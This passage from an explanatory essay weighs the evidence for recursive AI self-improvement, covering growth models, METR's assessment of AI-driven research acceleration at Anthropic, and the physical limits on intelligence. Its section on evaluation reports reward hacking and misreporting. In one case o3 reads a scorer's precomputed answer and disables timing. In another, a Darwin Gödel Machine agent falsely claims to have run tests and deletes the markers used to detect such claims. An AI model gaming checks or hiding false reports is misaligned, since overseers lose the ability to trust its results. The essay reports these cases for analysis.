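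The explosion could still be very large. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose each generation doubles *A*, and generation times follow the λ = 1.2 row of the table until they reach three months and stop shrinking. This happens after ten doublings, at about 70 months. By then *A* is about 1,000 times its starting level, and it keeps growing 16-fold a year.

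Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles at a fast but steady rate and eventually levels off. He warns that it might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example at the best neural networks can do or where the training data runs out.

### Experiments need compute

The growth model assumes that more researchers can make more progress with the same chips. But AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

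Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers then rises a millionfold while compute stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 250,000-fold. If it is one half, output less than doubles. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much output can grow by adding researchers alone.

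In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from ten years of data on four leading AI companies, and got two conflicting answers. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which means researchers can easily make up for a lack of compute. The other version accounted for the fact that the largest models keep growing, so an experiment at close to full size needs more compute each year. It gave about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra chips.

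Which version is right depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full size. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments can sometimes predict what will happen in much larger ones, and that better researchers might learn to predict more. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable past improvements helped large networks most, researchers running only small experiments could easily have missed their importance. If compute is the bottleneck, the supply of chips would limit progress, which would be slower than an explosion but would continue while companies kept building data centres.

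### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and has too little evidence. An explosion would require growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He argued that growth is likely to slow because research gets harder, physical resources run short, and a single slow step can hold up a whole process. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

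The growth model already accounts for research getting harder, through β, but the slow step is a more serious problem. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would become ten times faster and then stop accelerating. For it to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more of the remaining tenth. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. Nobody yet knows whether it will advance that fast, since there is little evidence about which tasks will be hardest to automate.

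The chess example is less persuasive. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. But chess doesn't offer much support for an explosion either, because nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and expect friction to slow it at some unknown point, producing an S-shaped curve. How capable machines are at that point matters more to the three-premise argument than the shape of the curve. If the feedback loop stopped after a hundredfold gain, Thorstad would be right to doubt an intelligence explosion, but machines might still be well beyond people.

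### Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its situation

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that no mind can become vastly more intelligent just by redesigning itself, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He thought that most of what people call human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. He also regarded science as a system that already improves itself, yet has made only linear progress despite exponentially growing effort.

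This is a good argument against a solitary machine reaching superintelligence just by thinking, but it works less well against an AI company. Artificial researchers start with the papers, programs and chips that human researchers use, and they can improve those tools as well as themselves. Burtsev therefore treats the whole research system as the thing that improves, including its laboratories, computers and any people who still work there.

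Chollet's evidence from science supports a high value of β. But scientific discoveries have never directly created new scientists in the way that more efficient software lets more artificial researchers run on the same hardware. The history of science therefore can't show whether λ would be greater than β once AI was improving its own successors.

### Training without an outside signal

Chollet's solitary machine would have only its own output to learn from. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this situation by training a language model on human text, then a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. The researchers called this degeneration model collapse.

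A model that trains on its own output loses rare things first. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 100 words, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. The mathematician Hector Zenil has since proved more generally that, as the share of outside data falls towards zero, a model that trains on its own samples loses variety and drifts away from the truth, whatever its design.

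Shumailov's team had replaced most or all of the human text with machine output in each generation, which developers have no reason to do. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added each model's output to it, and the errors stayed within a fixed limit however many generations they trained. Zhang and colleagues, however, cite a study in which even a tiny share of machine-made data could stop a larger training set from producing a better model. These results apply to unchecked output. Developers can avoid much of the problem by discarding bad answers, but they need a way to identify them.

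AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. After 44 million games in nine hours, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, by 155 wins to 6 in a match of 1,000 games. It could learn so much because the rules of chess determined who had won each game. The rules already implied which moves were good, and AlphaZero only had to work out which ones. Its progress was recursive in a limited sense, since better play gave it better games to learn from. But its learning algorithm remained the one its programmers had written, and its gains eventually levelled off.

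Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is strongest. AI research has a fairly strong signal, because an artificial researcher can run a new training method and check whether it reaches a given score with less compute. Zenil's result doesn't rule out a loop of AI systems doing AI research, because experiments keep bringing in information from outside the model.

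However, experiments test only what someone has decided to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop could accelerate the narrow capabilities, and probably mathematics and programming too, while skills that are hard to check improve at the old pace. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode without a matching increase in H. A narrow system might still help the broad capabilities catch up by discovering a general improvement, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

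## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Researchers have built small programs that improve other programs, and sometimes themselves. In these experiments, researchers can clearly see what changed and whether the change helped. The development of new frontier models matters far more, but many things change at once during that work, and AI companies keep most of the data private.

### Programs that improve programs

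In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program called an improver. It took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asked a language model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each version by the quality of the solutions it found to other problems. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver found better solutions than the original, even to kinds of problems not used in the rewriting. With the weaker GPT-3.5, rewriting made it worse on average. So a program can get better at improving programs, but this one needed a capable enough language model, and it did not change the model itself.

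AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar search on code that Google uses. People supply a starting program and an automatic test. Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. One search found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training repeats constantly. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut training time by 1%. Another search found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

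In this case AI helped to train its own successors, but the help was small. A 1% saving equals about a day and a half of progress at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate effective compute is growing. The saving also does little to make the next one easier to find, since a model that takes 1% less compute to train is no better at research. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said they take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

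The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the same month, is more directly recursive. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests in place of his proofs. It modifies a coding agent's harness, the software that lets the language model read files, edit them and run commands. An agent looks at tasks it has failed, proposes a change to its own harness and writes the code for it. If the new agent still works, the program scores it on a coding test and adds it to an archive. The program favours agents with high scores when it picks the next one to modify, but it chooses from the whole archive, so a mediocre agent can still lead to good ones.

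After 80 rounds, the best agent completed 50% of a set of real software repair tasks, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions before choosing one. The language model, the archive, the rule for picking parents and the tests stayed the same.

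Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the better agents were better at making further improvements. They ran a version in which the original agent made every change, and the resulting agents improved less. This makes sense because editing a harness is a coding task, and the agents were getting better at coding. However, a harness can only draw out abilities the model already has. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, and it did not improve the language model itself.

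### Trials with software developers

Developing a new language model takes hundreds of people, so one measure of AI's effect on research is whether it makes those people faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took about 20% longer with it.

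The trial used AI models from early 2025, so its measurement of how much AI tools help is out of date. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong about how much AI helps them, and even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but AI tools had become so popular that the design no longer worked. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. But if the developer submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore considers its new estimate of the speedup probably too low.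 The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably record the time each task took.

### What Anthropic reports

AI companies can measure what their staff produce without asking anyone to stop using AI. According to figures that Anthropic released in 2026, summarised by Tom's Hardware, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

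The speed test shows how quickly the models are improving at this kind of work, but Anthropic's real training runs did not become 52 times as fast. Engineers have usually removed most of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run, so even AlphaEvolve's 1% gain was valuable.

In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer added eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it used to take half their time and now goes eight times as fast, they finish the same mix of work only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), of METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as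 good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey cited there had too small a sample, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even a clear answer can be hard to interpret. On one literal reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy without its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

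### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

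METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The team compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
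| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 is lower because either the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

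Evidence from unreleased models makes it more likely that the pace really changed. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that were never released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the normal pace. The later internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

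Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Progress had already sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI found that this change coincided with the first reasoning models, which humans invented. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the latest acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times that level.

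The 80% is a judgement, and readers can't check how METR reached it. Anthropic was allowed to remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and that not everyone on METR's own team accepted the figure of about two.

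METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

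### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.
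2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling it without extra compute therefore requires nine times as much work from researchers.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work every month.

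Depending on the assumptions made in the first two steps, Cotra gets an initial speedup of four to nine times. The third step brings the rough estimate for the present to ten. This means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking, which is worth more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team loses time to coordination.

The squaring in the second step makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, on the assumption that AI caused the whole acceleration.

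| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The developers it studied in 2025 had also thought AI made them faster when it had slowed them down. The agreement between the two figures therefore adds little evidence.

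Cotra then considers what would happen if the speed-up compounded, with faster researchers building models that make them faster again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather have only its AIs doing research than the best human team in the world working without AI.

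Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, which is a different quantity. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, tripling the labour makes progress 1.83 times as fast. If compute for experiments grew 1.83-fold, the same acceleration would need only 1.83 times the labour. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

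The disagreement also affects how likely an intelligence explosion seems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress without compute running short. That would rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra researchers are useless without extra chips. But if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments grew too, the doubling is weaker evidence against a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

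### Choosing what to study

METR's index covers tasks with clear criteria for success, but research also requires judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, partly addresses this with new tests. The tests update METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

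The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regards the lack of such judgement as the main obstacle. He attributes much of the recent progress to training that rewards models for answers a computer can check, and argues that success on such tasks doesn't imply the other abilities self-improvement needs. He describes a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting again.

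Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which produces only noise. The comparison fits model collapse better than Anthropic's research, where people still redirect the work and experiments bring in new information. His evidence about open-ended research is harder to rebut, and the results of METR's tests of judgement are consistent with it.

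### Why evaluation is a bottleneck

A system can improve itself only if something identifies which changes are improvements. Chen and colleagues write that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human ...". If the signal is wrong, the system gets better at something other than what people intended.

Chance can mislead an agent that tests changes to its own harness. Suppose an agent that solves half of all tasks tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and tests each on 200 tasks. The scores will vary by about 3.5 percentage points through luck, and the best of the 100 will probably be about 59%. An agent that keeps the winner will record a gain of nine points without having improved. Testing the winner on new tasks would reveal the mistake, but new tasks take time and money.

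Capable systems also find ways to score well without doing the task. In a 2025 test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a piece of code run faster. The model wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed to time the code correctly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced an agent that cheated. Its agents sometimes reported running tests they hadn't run, so Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce these false reports, which they detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to interfere with them, which hid false reports instead of preventing them. Such cheating becomes more dangerous as AI systems do more of the research, because an agent that misreports its results can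 mislead whoever trains the next model.

Tests also become less informative once models can do nearly everything in them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Harder tests require longer tasks. At the $150 an hour METR paid developers in early 2025, a single human attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $30,000, and a reliable comparison requires many attempts. METR estimated how long people would take on its longest new tasks.

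Better checking would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifying a result from the earlier difficulty of choosing what to evaluate. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct, but not that it was worth proving. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile, and a loop that depends on the answer can't run quickly.

### Which kinds of self-improvement exist

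AI systems that refine their answers are established, as are systems that keep changes they make to themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. AI research is also partly automated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write code, repair research software and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

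Experiments clearly support recursive self-improvement only in a narrow form. Zelikman's improver and the Darwin Gödel Machine both became better at making further improvements, but their underlying language models did not change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu et al., 2026) similarly concludes from the wider research that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has shown that such improvement reliably accelerates.

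The models may now be part of a wider loop, since Claude helps Anthropic's staff build its successors and each successor so far has been better at research. But METR's index shows a single change to a faster pace rather than a pace that keeps rising. Better tools could produce such a change if all the researchers adopted them within a few months. A self-sustaining loop would make progress speed up again with each generation, even if Anthropic stopped adding compute and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

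## How much room there is above human performance

Even a research loop without bottlenecks could improve machines only up to whatever limit there is on intelligence. Harris's third assumption was that people are probably nowhere near that limit. He supported it mainly by placing minds on a line from the chicken to von Neumann. The line shows that minds differ in intelligence, but not that intelligence above von Neumann's is possible. Biology and physics give better reasons to think it is.

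### The limits of a human brain

The human brain is limited by the size of the mother's pelvis at birth, the energy available from food, and the blood's capacity to carry away heat. It makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, explains how strict the energy and cooling limits are. The brain normally has only enough energy for its neurons to fire about three times a second on average, and for no more than about 1% of them to fire at once. Cooling is limited because the blood that carries the heat away arrives already at body temperature.

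Signals in the brain also travel slowly, at about 120 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres, which is less than a millionth of the speed of light. Myelin, a fatty insulation around the fibres, speeds signals up, but according to Sandberg it also makes errors more common. A larger brain would have longer connections, so its distant parts would take longer to communicate.

Human thinking has other limits. Most adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind. A scientist may need 25 or 30 years to reach the frontier of a subject, has perhaps 40 years to work there, and can pass on only part of what they know. The neurologist Steven Novella adds in *Peak Intelligence* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2019) that biases and mental shortcuts sometimes keep people from thinking as clearly as they can.

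These are limits on cells, skulls and human lives, and a machine in a data centre has none of them.

### Did evolution stop at a peak?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species intelligent enough to start one would have been only just intelligent enough. Civilisation then developed much faster than brains could evolve. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, fewer than 500 generations.

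The fossil record complicates this argument. People had brains about as large as today's 300,000 years ago, although the shape of the brain kept changing. If those people were already intelligent enough to build a civilisation, humans did not build one soon after they became able to. Brain size may have levelled off because the disadvantages of further growth outweighed the benefits. An opponent of Chalmers could take that plateau as a sign that humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, or even at its upper limit.

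But natural selection favours reproduction, not intelligence. People whose brains needed 30% more food might have been cleverer and still have died out in a famine. Even if human brains strike the best balance between intelligence and food, engineers can supply a machine with more power.

Some trade-offs may lie within thinking itself, and in 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that these explain why people aren't already smarter. Stimulant drugs, for example, can help people who concentrate poorly but sometimes hinder those who concentrate well. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man who could remember almost any list for years but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed how much they changed from one moment to the next.

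However, Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which would not happen if every gain in one ability came at the expense of another. People with larger brains also tend to score slightly higher. A 2015 review of 88 studies by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation at 0.24.

Genetics suggests that even humans could be more intelligent than anyone alive today. Geneticists have linked more than a thousand places in the genome to education or test scores, each with a tiny effect. Suppose there were exactly 1,000, each with a helpful version that half of all people carry. The average person would have 500 helpful versions, and the luckiest of eight billion people would have about 600. Nobody knows what a person with all 1,000 would be like, since the effects might not add up so far from the average, but it would be surprising if anyone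 already had the best combination.

Chalmers doubts that humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and, at a local maximum, no small change in any of them would be an improvement. If there were 1,000 independent ways to vary and each had only a 1% chance of leading to an improvement, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. This overstates the case, since evolution has already made many of the easy improvements. But evolution could only take small steps that helped immediately, whereas designers can identify a better design that is further away and "leap" to it.

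### What physics allows

Any computer that throws information away has to give off heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is:

*k* × *T* × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. A brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

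In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would probably be enough, given the right software. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Carlsmith's main method starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

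Another of Carlsmith's methods starts from a program that recognises objects in photographs about as well as people do. Running it ten times a second takes about 10¹⁰ operations per second. If matching human vision properly would take 100 times as many, and this task uses 1% of the capacity of the brain's visual areas, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith says both assumptions are largely guesses. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus, but thought it less than 10% likely that the true requirement is above 10²¹.

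The figure of 7 × 10²¹ counts bits erased, while Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ counts arithmetic operations, so their ratio of seven million overstates how much more computation physics would allow on the same power. Adding two 8-bit numbers replaces 16 bits with about 8, so a standard adder erases at least 8 bits. An efficient multiplier of the usual design also discards its intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication. At that rate, twenty watts would be enough for only about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second, 10,000 times Carlsmith's estimate.

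Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a calculation doesn't have to erase any if its output determines its input. For example, someone who knows that 15 is the product of two primes can recover 3 and 5 from it, so in principle a computer could find the factors without erasing a bit.

Nobody knows how many bits a brain erases. Sandberg cites a simple model in which each spike loses about one bit. With 100 billion neurons firing about once a second, the Landauer minimum for a whole brain would be less than a billionth of a watt. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the minimum at 2.37 watts, close to the roughly 3 watts it attributes to computing and communication, which would make the brain almost as efficient as possible. However, this figure assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits, as a high-precision digital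 simulation might. Real synapses are much too noisy to need that precision. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that the energy of a single spike could erase almost eight billion bits at the Landauer minimum. If each spike erases only about one bit, as in the model Sandberg cites, the brain is far from the limit.

Computer chips have room to improve too. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy needed to switch a transistor at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a few thousand times Landauer's limit at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip can already perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, though it uses about 700 watts.

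In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. Sandberg calculated that, at the efficiency of an average computer, that much power would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. He added that AI developers don't have to copy every neuron and may need only the higher-level patterns that neurons produce, which could take far less computing.

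A machine also doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The ultimate physical limits on computation are much higher still. Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

Physics allows computers to do far more calculation than a brain does. Whether the extra calculation makes them more intelligent depends on the software.

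### A million times faster

Harris thought that speed alone would put machines far beyond people. He imagined an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, and argued that it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week because electronic circuits are about a million times as fast as biochemical ones. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, so his arithmetic is right. His comparison of circuits is also fair, since neurons peak at about 200 cycles per second, according to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, while processors run at billions.

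But a machine with faster circuits than a brain can still think more slowly if each thought takes more steps. A brain's neurons work in parallel, so it can recognise a face in a fraction of a second, even though each neuron has time to fire only a few times. Chips running a language model with 100 billion weights have to read all of them from memory for every fragment of text, which is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Eight H100 chips together can read about 27,000 gigabytes per second, so without special tricks they can produce about 130 fragments per second for one user, however fast their circuits are.

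How much faster machines are depends on the task:

| Task | Person | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 1,000 items | About an hour | Under a millisecond | Over 3 million times |
| Read a 100,000-word book | About 7 hours | A few seconds | Several thousand times |
| Translate 500,000 lines of code into another language | About 20 years | Under two weeks | About 500 times |
| Produce text | 2.5 words per second (speech) | About 40 to 150 words per second | 15 to 60 times |

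The sorting times come from Sandberg. Genewein and colleagues report that models can read several books in seconds, and give the software project as a recent example of AI work. The 20-year figure assumes that one programmer translates 100 lines per working day. A project like this can be split among many copies of a model, so the 500-fold gain doesn't measure the speed of a single mind. The figures for writing are typical of commercial models in 2025, and models run several times faster on specialised chips. But a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, which removes much of its speed advantage.

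At 50 times human speed, Harris's machine would do about a year's work in a week. That is far less than he claimed, but still more than any person could keep up with. Faster chips would increase the machine's speed advantage, and so could smaller models that need fewer steps.

Speed is weaker support for the third premise than Harris suggested. Chalmers doesn't count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Vinge illustrated why in a 1993 essay by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A fast mind can far surpass people only on problems that more time would solve.

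### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, describes this last form as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

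A large enough difference in speed is, in practice, a difference in what someone can do at all. A person with enough time and paper could carry out any algorithm, including one that runs a superintelligence, so in principle differences in the quality of thinking reduce to differences in speed. But running even a language model by hand, as the person in Searle's room runs a program, would take thousands of years per fragment of text.

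Collective superintelligence needs the least new technology. Companies and scientific fields already do things that no single person could, but they spend much of their effort on communication, and the number of possible pairs grows from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among 100. Genewein and colleagues list several ways in which digital systems avoid such overhead. Developers can copy a trained model along with everything in its memory, so they have to train an expert only once. Copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, while people have to put their knowledge into words. An operator can also pause a copy, back it up or move it to a better computer.

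These advantages grow with more compute, whereas human brains don't get faster or more numerous when chips improve. That growth is a large part of why Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems.

Copies, however, make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 identical copies with the same 60% accuracy all give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Developers would have to make the copies differ to benefit from a majority vote. Genewein and colleagues also mention an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think in deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little. Machines that exchange data freely may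 have less need to develop such abstractions.

### Tasks with low ceilings

Even a mind with all three advantages can't do better than a perfect score. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both players avoid mistakes. A careful child can learn to avoid them, so there is no room above human performance in this game.

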